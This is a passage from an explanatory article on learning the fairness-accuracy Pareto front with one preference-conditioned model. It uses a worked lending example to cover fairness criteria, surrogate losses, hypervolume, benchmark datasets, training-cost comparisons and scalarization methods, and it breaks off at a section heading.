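# Learning the whole fairness-accuracy Pareto front with a single model

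## What is the Pareto front between fairness and accuracy?

Fairness in machine learning is the study of how automated decisions affect different groups of people, such as men and women or different ethnic groups. Much of the work concerns classifiers, programs that learn from past cases how to sort new ones. A bank's classifier, for example, might predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. A classifier trained only for accuracy often approves one group at a much higher rate than another, and narrowing that gap usually makes it less accurate. The Pareto front between fairness and accuracy is the set of compromises at which a classifier can't be made fairer without becoming less accurate, or more accurate without becoming less fair. In *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2020) introduced the term Pareto front learning for the problem of training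 one model that can run at any point the user chooses on a Pareto front.

### Classifiers and fairness criteria

A binary classifier takes a description x of a person and returns one of two decisions, for example to grant a loan (Ŷ = 1) or refuse it (Ŷ = 0). Most classifiers first estimate the probability η(x) that the true outcome Y will be 1 (the applicant repays), and then compare this estimate, called the score, with a threshold. The error rate is the share of people for whom decision and outcome differ, P(Ŷ ≠ Y), and accuracy is one minus the error rate. A sensitive attribute S, such as gender or race, divides the people into groups, here A and B.

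Group fairness criteria require some rate to be equal across the groups:

- Demographic parity: each group receives positive decisions at the same rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B).
- Equal opportunity: people who deserve a positive decision receive it at the same rate in each group, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = B). This rate is the true positive rate.
- Equalized odds: equal opportunity holds, and the same equation also holds for people with Y = 0, whose rate of positive decisions is the false positive rate.

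The fairness gap is the absolute difference between the two sides of the fairness criterion's equation, so a model with a gap of zero is perfectly fair by that criterion. Equalized odds has two such differences, so defining a single gap requires a rule for combining them.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity. They objected that parity lets a lender pick qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. Parity also rules out a perfect predictor (Ŷ = Y) whenever the groups repay at different rates, whereas equalized odds always allows one. A lender who refuses everyone trivially satisfies all of these criteria, so a fairness gap means little without the error rate.

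### A lending example

Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan, and the lender knows each applicant's probability of repaying.

| Probability of repaying (η) | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B | Change in expected mistakes from accepting one (1 − 2η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 30 | −0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 20 | +0.2 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 50 | +0.4 |

Refusing an applicant is a mistake with probability η, and accepting the same applicant is a mistake with probability 1 − η. The difference, 1 − 2η, is the figure in the last column. To make as few mistakes as possible, a lender accepts every applicant with η above 0.5 and refuses the rest, so the probability of a mistake on each applicant is the smaller of η and 1 − η. The average of this probability over a population is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on it. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy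 Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) builds its estimate of the front from this error rate. Here, the lender expects 60 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.3 = 24 mistakes in group A and 30 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.4 + 50 × 0.3 = 29 in group B, for a total of 53 in 200 decisions, an error rate of 26.5%. The lender accepts 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so the parity gap is 0.30.

The lender can narrow the gap by accepting the 20 people in group B who repay with probability 0.4. Each acceptance adds 0.2 expected mistakes, 4 in all, so the error rate rises to 57/200, or 28.5%, and the gap falls to 0.10. Accepting 10 of the 50 people in B's lowest band adds another 10 × 0.4 = 4 expected mistakes, which raises the error rate to 30.5% and reduces the gap to zero.

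No other way of closing the gap adds fewer mistakes. Each group has 100 members, so changing one decision in the right direction always narrows the gap by 0.01. Accepting someone from B's middle band adds 0.2 mistakes on average, accepting someone from its lowest band adds 0.4, and refusing one of A's strong applicants adds 0.6. The lender therefore accepts everyone in B's middle band first, then turns to the lowest band, and reaches parity before it has reason to refuse anyone in group A.

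*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) proves a general version with an exchange argument. If a rule accepts one member of a group while refusing another who is more likely to repay, swapping the two decisions improves the lender's expected result without changing the group's acceptance rate, so the original rule cannot be a best compromise. Under demographic parity, a rule with no such swap left applies a threshold within each group, so every point on the front comes from a pair of group thresholds. In the example, B's final threshold falls inside a band of 50 identical applicants, and the lender would need a lottery to pick ten of them. No lottery is needed when scores vary continuously.

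They do not remove the objection of Hardt and his co-authors. At the parity point, the lender accepts ten people from group B whose chance of repaying is 0.3 and refuses all forty people from group A with the same chance. The lender equalizes rates between groups by treating equal risks unequally, and no point on the parity front resolves that conflict.

### Dominance and the shape of the front

One rule dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose the lender accepted 20 people from B's lowest band instead of 20 from its middle band. The gap would be 0.10 and the error rate 30.5%. The rule that accepts the middle band dominates this one because it has the same gap and an error rate two percentage points lower. The parity rule also dominates it, with the same error rate and no gap.

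The Pareto front is the set of achievable pairs of error and fairness gap that no other achievable pair dominates. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) defines it over every possible classifier on the full data distribution, which is what "true front" means from here on. It is sometimes confused with a weaker notion, weak Pareto optimality. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (Wei and Niethammer, 2021) calls a rule weakly Pareto optimal if no other rule is strictly better on all objectives at once. Refusing all 200 applicants meets this definition because its fairness gap is zero, and no rule can have a smaller one. But its error rate is 53.5%, and the parity rule dominates it.

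With error on the horizontal axis and the parity gap on the vertical, the example's front starts at the upper left, at 26.5% error and a gap of 0.30. It drops steeply to 28.5% and 0.10, with each 0.01 reduction in the gap adding 0.1 percentage points of error. It then runs half as steeply to 30.5% and zero, with each 0.01 reduction adding 0.2 points. Every additional acceptance gives one point along these two lines, and lotteries fill the spaces between. No rule falls below or to the left of the front. The bend towards the lower-left corner is typical. Sharma and colleagues rely on the true front being monotone and convex, which means that each further reduction of the gap adds at least as much error as an equal reduction before it. For a lender, the first improvements in fairness therefore add the least error, and closing the last part of the gap can add as much error as closing most of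 it. In the example, the last third of the gap accounts for half of the added error.

### Preferences, surrogate losses and hypervolume

A user usually specifies an operating point, meaning the trade-off at which the model runs, with a preference vector. This is a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, each giving the weight on one objective. With two objectives it is r = (r₁, r₂), where r₁ is the weight on error and r₂ is the weight on the gap. Navon and colleagues interpret this vector in two ways, which can lead to very different operating points for the same user.

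On the first reading the numbers are weights, and the model should minimise r₁ × error + r₂ × gap. With r = (0.5, 0.5) the lender's unconstrained rule scores 0.2825, the middle rule 0.1925 and the parity rule 0.1525, so equal weights select the parity rule. Any weight on the gap above about 0.17 does the same, and the middle rule scores lowest only for weights between about 0.09 and 0.17. On the second reading r is the direction of a ray from the origin in the space of losses, and the model should reach the point on the front where r₁ × error = r₂ × gap. For r = (0.5, 0.5) error and gap must be equal. The lender comes closest by accepting three people from B's middle band, with an error rate of 26.8% and a gap of 0.27. That is almost none of the possible improvement, although the same r gives full parity on the first reading.

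Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers a loss. Error rate and fairness gap can't serve as that loss because they change only when someone's score crosses the threshold. A small step usually changes neither, so the gradient is zero. Researchers therefore train on surrogate losses, which are smooth stand-ins for these measures. The standard surrogate for error is cross-entropy, which is −[Y log p + (1 − Y) log(1 − p)] for a person with score p and is large when the model is confident and wrong. For the parity gap, *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (Taufiq, Ton and Liu, 2024) describes surrogates that take the difference between the groups' average scores, either directly or after passing each score through a smooth function.

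A surrogate can differ considerably from the measure it replaces. If the lender's scores equal the true probabilities, the average score is 0.60 in group A and 0.47 in group B. The surrogate, which is the difference between these averages, is therefore 0.13, while the parity gap under a common threshold of 0.5 is 0.30. Raising the scores of B's twenty middle applicants from 0.40 to 0.49 would shrink the surrogate to 0.112 without changing any decisions, whereas raising them to 0.51 would change all twenty decisions.

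Comparing whole fronts calls for a number that summarises a set of points, and the most common is the hypervolume. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define it, for objectives that one wants to minimise, as the size of the region that the set weakly dominates, up to a chosen reference point. Here "weakly" means at least as good on every objective. In symbols, for a set of points P and a reference point z,

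H(P) = size of the union of all boxes [p, z] with p in P and p ≤ z.

With two objectives, the boxes are rectangles and the hypervolume is an area. A set has a large hypervolume if its points lie close to the true front and spread along it.

With the reference point at (0.40, 0.40), an error rate of 40% and a gap of 0.40, slicing the region by error rate gives the three lending rules a hypervolume of 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.095 × 0.40 = 0.046. Removing the middle rule reduces it to 0.042, a loss of almost 9%. With the reference point at (1, 1), removing the same rule reduces the hypervolume from 0.727 to 0.723, a loss of about half a percent. Hypervolumes are therefore comparable only under the same reference point, and a distant one makes real differences between fronts look negligible.

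### What a front depends on

How much accuracy is lost for a given gain in fairness depends on the dataset, the fairness criterion and the class of models. Changing any of these can shift the Pareto front substantially.

The front depends most obviously on the data. Taufiq and colleagues compare two imagined crime datasets, one from a community where crime rates are the same in every racial group and one where history has made them unequal. Predictions that ignore race lose more accuracy in the second community than in the first. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect in US census data by changing only the income that counts as high. Enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy significantly more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near the customary $50,000. The effect of the same fairness methods also varied greatly between states.

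On some datasets, a classifier trained only for accuracy already has a small fairness gap, so there is little to trade off. For *FFB*, a benchmark of fairness methods, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary classifiers with no fairness term and measured the parity gap between men and women. The gap was 0.167 on a common income dataset but only 0.006 on a task of predicting employment. A parity front that starts at 0.006 has almost no length, so any method will look good on it. Han and colleagues advise against using such data to test fairness methods.

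The fairness criterion also matters, as that employment task shows. The gap between men and women there was about 0.108 by the benchmark's measure of equalized odds. The lending example is similar. In expectation, 60 applicants in group A and 47 in group B would repay, and one can compute the other gaps for the same three rules from these totals.

| Rule | Expected error | Parity gap | True positive rate gap | False positive rate gap |
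|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone above 0.5 | 26.5% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Also accept B's 20 applicants at 0.4 | 28.5% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Also accept 10 of B's applicants at 0.3 | 30.5% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The last step removes the parity gap but creates a wide gap in false positive rates, because group B now receives more of the loans that end in default. It is also not the best step towards equal opportunity. Accepting an applicant from B's lowest band adds only 0.3 expected repayers to group B's count, whereas refusing one of A's strong applicants removes 0.8 from group A's. Once the middle band has been accepted, the most accurate way to equalise true positive rates is to refuse about nine strong applicants in group A, which gives an error rate of 31.2%. A lender who follows the equal-opportunity front therefore refuses good borrowers who would be accepted on the parity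 front.

Both fronts depend on what counts as an error. With a 0.5 threshold, refusing a good borrower counts as equally bad as accepting a defaulter. Wilms and Heitz replace error with a general measure of the decision maker's benefit. In one of their illustrations, a good loan earns 1 and a bad one loses 0.5, so the most profitable threshold is one third. A lender with those returns would accept B's middle band from the outset, and the parity gap would start at 0.10 instead of 0.30.

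The class of models also limits which trade-offs are achievable. Suppose the lender must apply one cut-off to both groups, as a law against using group membership might require. Cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.35 still give the first two points of the front. But the only cut-offs that close the gap completely accept everyone or refuse everyone, and the better of these has an error rate of 46.5% instead of 30.5%. Taufiq and colleagues therefore define the best trade-off for a given class of models, such as neural networks of a certain design, as the smallest fairness gap that any model in the class can achieve at a given accuracy. The front for a restricted class can match the true front but never improve on it. Even for a fixed class, finding the exact curve requires full knowledge of the data distribution, as Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) point out in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*,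 so a front computed from a finite sample is an estimate.

### The datasets

Experiments on fairness fronts reuse a few public datasets. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counted 118 articles that used Adult and 81 that used COMPAS, compared with 19 for Bank, 16 for CelebA and 11 for Default. The number of records in each dataset varies slightly with how researchers clean the data.

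- Adult holds about 45,000 people from a 1994 US census survey; the task is to predict an income above $50,000, and the sensitive attribute is gender or race.
- COMPAS holds the criminal histories of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida; the task, as *FairRF* (2026) describes it, is to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years, usually with race or gender as the sensitive attribute.
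- Default covers 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan in 2005, with gender as the usual sensitive attribute; according to *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021), the task is to predict a default on the next month's payment.
- Bank records a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, with 41,000 to 45,000 clients; the task is to predict who will open a term deposit, and the sensitive attribute is age.
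- ACS is a family of tasks that Ding and colleagues built from the American Community Survey as a successor to Adult, among them income (1.66 million people in the 2018 data) and employment (3.24 million).
- CelebA consists of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces; classifiers predict labels such as "smiling", "wavy hair" or "attractive", with gender or age as the sensitive attribute.
- UTKFace consists of 23,705 face photographs; the usual task is to predict an age class, with gender or race as the sensitive attribute.
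- FairFace is a collection of face photographs with labels for race, gender and age, which its makers balanced across racial groups.

Adult, the most popular of them, is also unusual. Its $50,000 cut-off was at the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but at the 88th percentile among Black people and the 89th among women. Because a larger share of these groups falls below the cut-off, a simple classifier is more accurate for them than for the whole population. Ding and colleagues measured 92.7% accuracy for women and 85% overall. Models more often do worse on disadvantaged groups, so a front traced on Adult alone is weak evidence of how much accuracy must be given up for fairness elsewhere.

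## Why train one model for every preference?

An ordinary training run produces a classifier with one balance between fairness and accuracy, so a bank that wants a different balance has to train again. A preference-conditioned model avoids this by taking the preference as an input. Researchers argue for such models partly because users' preferences are unknown, varied or changeable, and partly because training a separate model for each preference takes more compute.

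### Unknown, varied and changing preferences

Navon and colleagues observe that users often can't name their trade-off before training. Without the front, the lender in the example above can't know how much closing the last part of the gap would increase error. For the same reason, Taufiq and colleagues object to uniform limits, such as a rule that every model's gap must stay below 10%. In their experiments, a gap near zero was much easier to reach on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, than on COMPAS. On CelebA, the smallest achievable gap rose steeply only once accuracy passed 90%. But a user who needs the front only to make one choice can use it once and then deploy an ordinary model trained for the chosen point.

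The case for a single model is stronger when preferences differ between uses. *You Only Debias Once* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the right balance between accuracy and fairness depends on the stakes, and cites a survey for the claim that people put accuracy first when the stakes are high. That survey, *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019), asked crowd workers which of three hypothetical algorithms was morally preferable.

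| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Intermediate | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Most equal | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Participants gave accuracy more weight when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted flu severity. They also gave accuracy more weight when a prediction of reoffending would determine jail time than when it would set bail.

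This is weaker support than Han and colleagues suggest. Equality in the survey meant equal accuracy for women and men, whereas their own method mostly targets demographic parity. The most accurate algorithm was also more accurate for both sexes than the most equal one, so participants who preferred it did not have to sacrifice one group's accuracy for the other's. And a hospital would need different models for skin cancer and flu whatever its preferences. Only the criminal justice questions, where one prediction serves two decisions with different stakes, resemble the situation that calls for an adjustable model. In the study's main experiment, Srivastava and colleagues showed participants pairs of equally accurate algorithms and asked which one discriminated more. Demographic parity best matched the answers of 80% of participants for crime and 73% for cancer, which gives no sign that people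 want different criteria in the two domains.

The regional argument has weaker support. Han and colleagues write that the labour market may expect much stronger fairness in Germany than in North America. They cite *Fairness and the employment contract* (Gerlach, Levine and colleagues, 2008), a study of attitudes to layoffs and pay cuts. The working-paper version, *The Acceptability of Layoffs and Pay Cuts* (2006), reports surveys of about 2,000 people in Silicon Valley and Canada in 1997–98 and about 3,000 in Germany in 2004. In one scenario, a company doing satisfactory business cuts a current employee's pay after unemployment has risen. About 33% of the Silicon Valley respondents considered this fair, compared with about 16% of the Germans. None of the scenarios involved an algorithm, or differences between men and women or between ethnic groups. The surveys are therefore not evidence that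 different countries need different operating points, though their discrimination laws may well differ in ways that call for them.

Sakata and Fukuchi imagine a company that launches a large language model with a fairness-accuracy trade-off that meets current guidelines. Months later the guidelines become stricter, and retraining the whole model would be too expensive. They use this hypothetical case to motivate a method with movable thresholds, but it supports any method that lets the company adjust the trade-off after training. Their experiments use far smaller models that classify face photographs and tabular records.

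In some problems outside fairness classification, preferences change much faster. Navon and colleagues give the example of software that routes traffic through a computer network, which has to balance bandwidth, delay and fairness. The right balance varies between applications and can shift continuously, so retraining for every shift would be impractical. By contrast, a lender whose regulator revises a rule every few years only needs to retrain once per revision.

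### How many separate models would a front need?

The obvious alternative is to train a separate model for each preference. Suppose a developer fixes the weight on error at 1 and tries k different weights for each of the other objectives. With m objectives in total, every combination of weights requires its own model, which makes

k^(m − 1) models.

The number of separate models grows exponentially with the number of objectives, which Navon and colleagues call one of the two main drawbacks of the approach. With k = 10, a front between error and one fairness gap takes ten models. Equalized odds, which has two gaps, takes 100, and a problem with seven objectives takes a million. The count depends on the grid, so if the developer uses preference vectors that sum to one, with every weight a multiple of 0.1, the three cases take 11, 66 and 8,008 models.

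The exponential argument is therefore weak for the usual front, which has only two objectives. Even ten models may be more than that front needs. In the lending example, three rules and the lotteries between them cover the whole front. A developer who is allowed to randomise decisions needs only a few well-placed models, though applicants may reasonably object to a lottery.

### Training time

The published comparisons cover very different models, but they agree on the main point.

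| Experiment | One conditioned model | Separate models | Conditioned run relative to one separate run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navon and colleagues, Adult, weighted sum | 1.1 min | 9.0 min for 10 | 1.2 |
| Navon and colleagues, Adult, ray | 1.8 min | 15.5 min for 10 | 1.2 |
| Navon and colleagues, SARCOS (seven objectives), weighted sum | 0.2 h | 3.3 h for 20 | 1.2 |
| Taufiq and colleagues, average over experiments | 105 min | about 4,000 min for 40 | 1.05 |
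| Han and colleagues, ACS employment | 4.25 s | 353 s for 100 | 1.2 |

The conditioned models in the first three rows are hypernetworks, which output the weights of another network. "Weighted sum" and "ray" are the two ways to interpret the preference vector described above. Training on a weighted sum is also called linear scalarization. On Adult, the objectives were a classification loss and two fairness losses, one for false positives and one for false negatives.

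The figures for Han and colleagues come from their table of running times, which contradicts their text. The table lists 3.53 seconds for one fixed model and 4.25 seconds for theirs, but the text gives 3.53 seconds for their model and 425 seconds for 100 fixed models. The text appears to have swapped the two models' times, so the saving over 100 fixed models is about 83-fold, not 120-fold.

Such multiples mostly reflect how many separate models the researchers counted. The last column is a better guide because it compares one conditioned run with one ordinary run. In these experiments, a conditioned model took 5% to about 20% longer to train than an ordinary one. The largest overhead Navon and his co-authors report is about 60%, for the ray version on SARCOS. Even that is less than the time for a second run, so the conditioned model is faster if a user wants two or more operating points.

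The time saved by training one model matters little if a few separate models would cover the front equally well. To check whether they would, Navon and colleagues trained 30 separate models on Adult and measured the hypervolume of subsets of different sizes. Their ray-based hypernetwork reached a similar or larger hypervolume about ten times faster. They also tried evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of solutions at once, but these performed poorly on the fairness task even after two days.

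A single conditioned model also takes fewer runs to tune. A developer who tries a new learning rate sees its effect on the whole front after one run, whereas ten separate models need ten runs. Navon and his co-authors avoided the extra runs by tuning the separate models at one preference and reusing those settings for all the others. This may have left some of the separate models worse than they could have been, which would bias comparisons of quality against them.

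A conditioned model saves little training time over post-processing, which changes a trained classifier's decisions, usually through group-specific thresholds, without retraining it. Sakata and Fukuchi timed both on the same hardware. On CelebA, training took 1,770 seconds for the conditioned model and 1,780 for the classifier used for thresholding. On Adult, it took 79 and 75 seconds. Two methods that need a new model for each operating point took 2,240 and 4,580 seconds per model on CelebA, or roughly 6 and 13 hours for ten points. But some post-processing is slower. One method tested by Taufiq and colleagues solves a new optimisation problem for each fairness level. It took 95 minutes for the base classifier and 10 minutes for each of 40 levels, 495 minutes in all, compared with 105 for their conditioned model.

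### Storage, auditing and switching

A single model doesn't always save storage. In the fairness experiments of Navon and colleagues, the hypernetwork's last layer had 25 inputs, so it stored at least 25 numbers for every weight of the classifier it produced, whereas ten separate classifiers would store only ten. For a larger image classifier, ResNet-18, they generated the weights in pieces that share most of the hypernetwork's parameters. Five separate copies of ResNet-18 have 57 million weights in total, and the hypernetwork matched their hypervolume with about a fiftieth as many trainable parameters. The model of Han and colleagues stores two full sets of weights, so it saves space only when it replaces three or more models. Storage is unlikely to decide the choice between one model and several for classifiers of this size, since 57 million weights at four bytes each take up less than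 a quarter of a gigabyte.

A conditioned model can take more work to audit than separate models. Each preference setting gives a different classifier, and an auditor has to measure its error rate and fairness gap on held-out data. A conditioned model has a continuous range of these classifiers to check, rather than the ten that come from training ten separate models. Some may violate local rules, a risk that Han and colleagues acknowledge for regions that regulate fairness. The auditor can limit the work by approving a short list of settings and forbidding the rest, but this removes much of the model's flexibility.

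An auditor may also want to know whether the conditioned model is as good as a model trained for one preference. Taufiq and colleagues check this by training two ordinary models, which raises the total time from 105 minutes to about 305, still about a thirteenth of the time for 40 separate models. The learned front also helps auditors assess other people's models, because it indicates how small a fairness gap is achievable at a given accuracy.

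The conditioned model's clearest advantage over separate models is in switching between trade-offs. When a user asks for a new trade-off, Sakata and Fukuchi record an adaptation time of zero for the conditioned model and 0.05 seconds for recalculating thresholds on CelebA. Methods that train one model per point must train a new one. However, the zero covers only changing the weight on fairness, and a regulator is more likely to limit the gap itself. Sakata and Fukuchi had to search for the weight that produced each target gap, with a new round of predictions for each weight they tried. This search takes far less computation than retraining, but thresholds reach a target gap more directly. Separate models are also quick to switch between if someone has already trained and stored them, so a conditioned model helps most when users ask for trade-offs that nobody anticipated.

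### When separate models are enough

The argument for saving training time is weakest for small models. On Adult, Han and colleagues trained a fixed model in 0.42 seconds and their adjustable one in 0.58. A hundred fixed models would take 42 seconds, and a developer who can wait that long has little reason to accept a more complicated model. The dataset alone does not determine whether a model is small. Navon and colleagues took 0.9 minutes to train one separate model for Adult, and Sakata and Fukuchi took between 100 and 115 seconds with larger networks. Even at the slowest of these speeds, training ten separate models, one for each operating point, takes less than 20 minutes.

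The case for a conditioned model is also weaker when the law fixes a single operating point. If the law limits the fairness gap, a developer who trains on a weighted sum may need several runs to find the weight that meets the limit, and a conditioned model can replace most of that search. Once the developer knows the weight, though, one more ordinary run gives a classifier for that point alone, which is easier to audit and which nobody can later move to a setting that breaks the law. If the limit changes, the developer has to repeat the work, which is a serious burden when training takes weeks rather than a minute.

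## How is the front traced with one model per point?

Older methods trace a Pareto front by training many models, each for a different trade-off, and discarding the dominated ones. Preference-conditioned models borrow their training objectives from these methods, which differ in how they turn a preference into a training problem. To see the effect of this difference, suppose a developer has only three classifiers to choose from.

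| Model | Error | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Middle | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Fair | 0.20 | 0.05 |

None of them dominates another, so all three are on the front for this class of models.

### Weighted sums, gap limits and Chebyshev scalarization

Let θ be a model's parameters, L(θ) the loss that represents error and G(θ) the loss that represents the fairness gap. The weighted-sum method described above minimises r₁ L(θ) + r₂ G(θ), training a new model for each pair of weights (r₁, r₂). Wei and Niethammer point out that most methods that build fairness into training already do this. These methods minimise error plus λ times a penalty for unfairness, which is the same problem with λ = r₂/r₁. If both weights are positive, an exact minimiser is Pareto optimal, because any model that dominated it would have a smaller weighted sum.

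A Pareto optimal model, however, need not minimise any weighted sum. With weight w on error and 1 − w on the gap, the accurate, middle and fair models score 0.30 − 0.20w, 0.18 − 0.02w and 0.05 + 0.15w. The middle model scores lower than the accurate one only if w is below 0.67, and lower than the fair one only if w is above 0.76, so no weight meets both conditions. On a graph of error against gap, points with the same sum for a given weight lie on a straight line, and minimising the sum means sliding that line towards the origin as long as it touches a model. The segment joining the accurate and fair models passes between the middle model and the origin, so the last model the line touches is always one of those two.

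The constraint method is to

minimise L(θ) subject to G(θ) ≤ ε,

and the developer varies the limit ε instead of the weights. In the example, any limit from 0.18 to just under 0.30 gives the middle model. The method suits a regulator who caps the gap, but constrained training is harder than minimising a sum. Liu and Vicente (2020), in *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, tested it on logistic regression, a simple classifier that scores people with a weighted sum of their features. They limited the covariance between the sensitive attribute and this score, with 100 evenly spaced limits on Adult and 1,500 on synthetic data. Both functions were convex, so in principle each limit should have given a point on the front. In practice, 70% to 80% of the models were dominated.

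Chebyshev scalarization replaces the sum with a maximum:

minimise max( λ₁ |L(θ) − z₁|, λ₂ |G(θ) − z₂| ),

where z₁ and z₂ are the lowest values that each loss can reach on its own. Only the larger of the two weighted shortfalls counts, so training always works on the objective that is further behind. Take z = (0, 0), with a weight of 0.53 on error and 0.47 on the gap. The accurate model scores max(0.053, 0.141) = 0.141, the middle one max(0.0848, 0.0846) = 0.085, and the fair one max(0.106, 0.024) = 0.106, so the middle model wins. The result depends on z. If the developer measures shortfalls from the best values among the three models, 0.10 and 0.05, the same weights select the fair model, and the middle one wins only when the weight on error is between about 0.57 and 0.80.

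Every Pareto optimal model minimises this maximum for some choice of weights, so Wei and Niethammer prefer it to the weighted sum, though a minimiser may be only weakly Pareto optimal. They trained 1,500 networks for each of three tasks, one for each combination of 15 weights and 100 random splits of the data. Each network took about half an hour to train. After they removed the dominated models, 44 remained for Adult with gender as the sensitive attribute, 33 for Adult with race and 89 for COMPAS. A rival method, in which a second network is trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the classifier's scores, left 13, 9 and 27 respectively.

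These counts are weak evidence for Chebyshev scalarization. The rival method minimises a weighted combination but measures unfairness differently, so the comparison can't separate the effect of taking the maximum from the effect of the unfairness measure. The counts also use a fairness measure closely related to one that Wei and Niethammer's networks were trained to minimise and the rival's were not. Many different weights produced nearly identical networks, so a user who adjusted the weights would often have seen no change.

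### When a weighted sum is enough

A lottery between the accurate model and the fair model dominates the middle model. Suppose that, for each applicant, the developer uses the accurate model with probability 0.52 and the fair model with probability 0.48. The expected error is 0.52 × 0.10 + 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.148, which is 1.2 percentage points lower than the middle model's. Each group's acceptance rate is a weighted average of its rates under the two models, so the gap is at most 0.52 × 0.30 + 0.48 × 0.05 = 0.18, no larger than the middle model's.

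The same argument works for any two classifiers h₀ and h₁. Let D(h) be group A's acceptance rate minus group B's, so that the parity gap is |D(h)|. A lottery that uses h₁ with probability t has

error = (1 − t) error(h₀) + t error(h₁),

gap = |(1 − t) D(h₀) + t D(h₁)| ≤ (1 − t) |D(h₀)| + t |D(h₁)|.

A lottery between two classifiers has a point on the graph that is on the straight segment between theirs or directly below it. A front that includes lotteries is therefore convex, meaning that it can't bulge away from the origin. At every point of a convex front, some straight line touches the front without crossing it, and the line's slope gives weights for which that point minimises the weighted sum. So with randomised classifiers, weighted sums can reach the whole demographic parity front. The proof also covers equal opportunity, because a true positive rate is an average over a fixed set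 of people. It doesn't cover criteria such as equal precision, because precision (the share of accepted people who deserved acceptance) is an average over the people accepted, who differ from one classifier to another.

Weighted sums fail in the example because the developer has only three deterministic models, not because error and parity conflict. A richer class of models reduces the problem. If scores vary continuously and each group can have its own threshold, deterministic rules are enough to reach the true front, which is convex.

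Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, prove a related theorem that treats each group's loss as an objective. They assume that averaging the scores of any two models in the class gives another model in the class, and that the losses are convex functions of the scores, as cross-entropy is. The front is then convex, and weighted sums of the losses recover all of it. They argue that neural networks meet the first condition because large networks can approximate any function, even though the loss is far from convex in the network's parameters. This is an idealisation for a network of fixed size, and gradient descent may not find the minimum anyway. The theorem also doesn't extend to every fairness gap, because averaging scores can lower one group's loss more than the other's and so widen the difference between them. A lottery between the two models avoids this problem,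 because each group's expected loss is exactly the average of its losses under the two models.

Even on a convex front, some trade-offs can be hard to reach by changing the weight. All points on a straight stretch have the same weighted sum at one particular weight, and at any other weight one end of the stretch has a lower sum than the rest. The front in the lending example consists of two such stretches, so in practice the lender gets one of three corner rules whatever the weight. Limiting the gap to 0.05 instead gives a point between corners, where the lender accepts B's middle band and five people from its lowest band, with an error rate of 29.5%.

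### Multiple-gradient descent

The methods above fix a formula before training begins. Multiple-gradient descent, which Désidéri proposed in 2012, chooses new weights at every step so that both losses fall. With g₁ and g₂ as the gradients of the two losses, it finds the shortest vector of the form

d = α g₁ + (1 − α) g₂, with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1,

and takes a small step in the opposite direction. For two losses the solution is α = g₂·(g₂ − g₁) / |g₁ − g₂|², cut off at 0 and 1.

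Suppose a model has two parameters, and the two losses have gradients g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Gradient descent on the equal-weight sum of the losses moves against (1, 1), which reduces the first loss at a rate of 2 and leaves the second unchanged at first. The formula gives α = 0.4 and d = (0.2, 0.6), and moving against d reduces both losses at a rate of 0.4. Training stops when d is zero, at which point the model is Pareto stationary, a weaker condition than Pareto optimality.

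The user can't choose where this happens. In *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019) ran the method ten times on a test problem with a concave front, and every run ended near the middle of the front. The starting point also limits what a run can reach. An untrained network that refuses nearly everyone might have an error rate of 0.45 and a gap of 0.02. A method that never raises either loss can't take it to the middle model, because the gap would have to rise to 0.18.

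Liu and Vicente trace a whole front with multiple-gradient descent by using the randomness of training. They start with five random models and run several short bursts of training from each one. Each burst uses different random batches to estimate the gradients, so bursts from the same model produce different models. They then delete the dominated models and repeat the process with the rest, up to 1,500 models. Their losses are the usual logistic loss and the squared covariance between the sensitive attribute and the score.

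Liu and Vicente compared their method with the constraint method on 20 synthetic datasets and 20 random splits of Adult. The constraint method's surviving models were slightly less likely to be dominated. Liu and Vicente's method spread its models better along the front, generally achieved a larger hypervolume and took less computing time. On Adult, the parity gap between men and women fell almost to zero with a loss of about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

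The covariance surrogate worked less well for equal opportunity on COMPAS. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the most accurate model wrongly predicted reoffending for 35% of black defendants and 17.5% of white defendants. For the model trained to zero covariance, the rates were 28% and 23%, which still left a gap of 5 percentage points.

### Cones: Pareto multi-task learning

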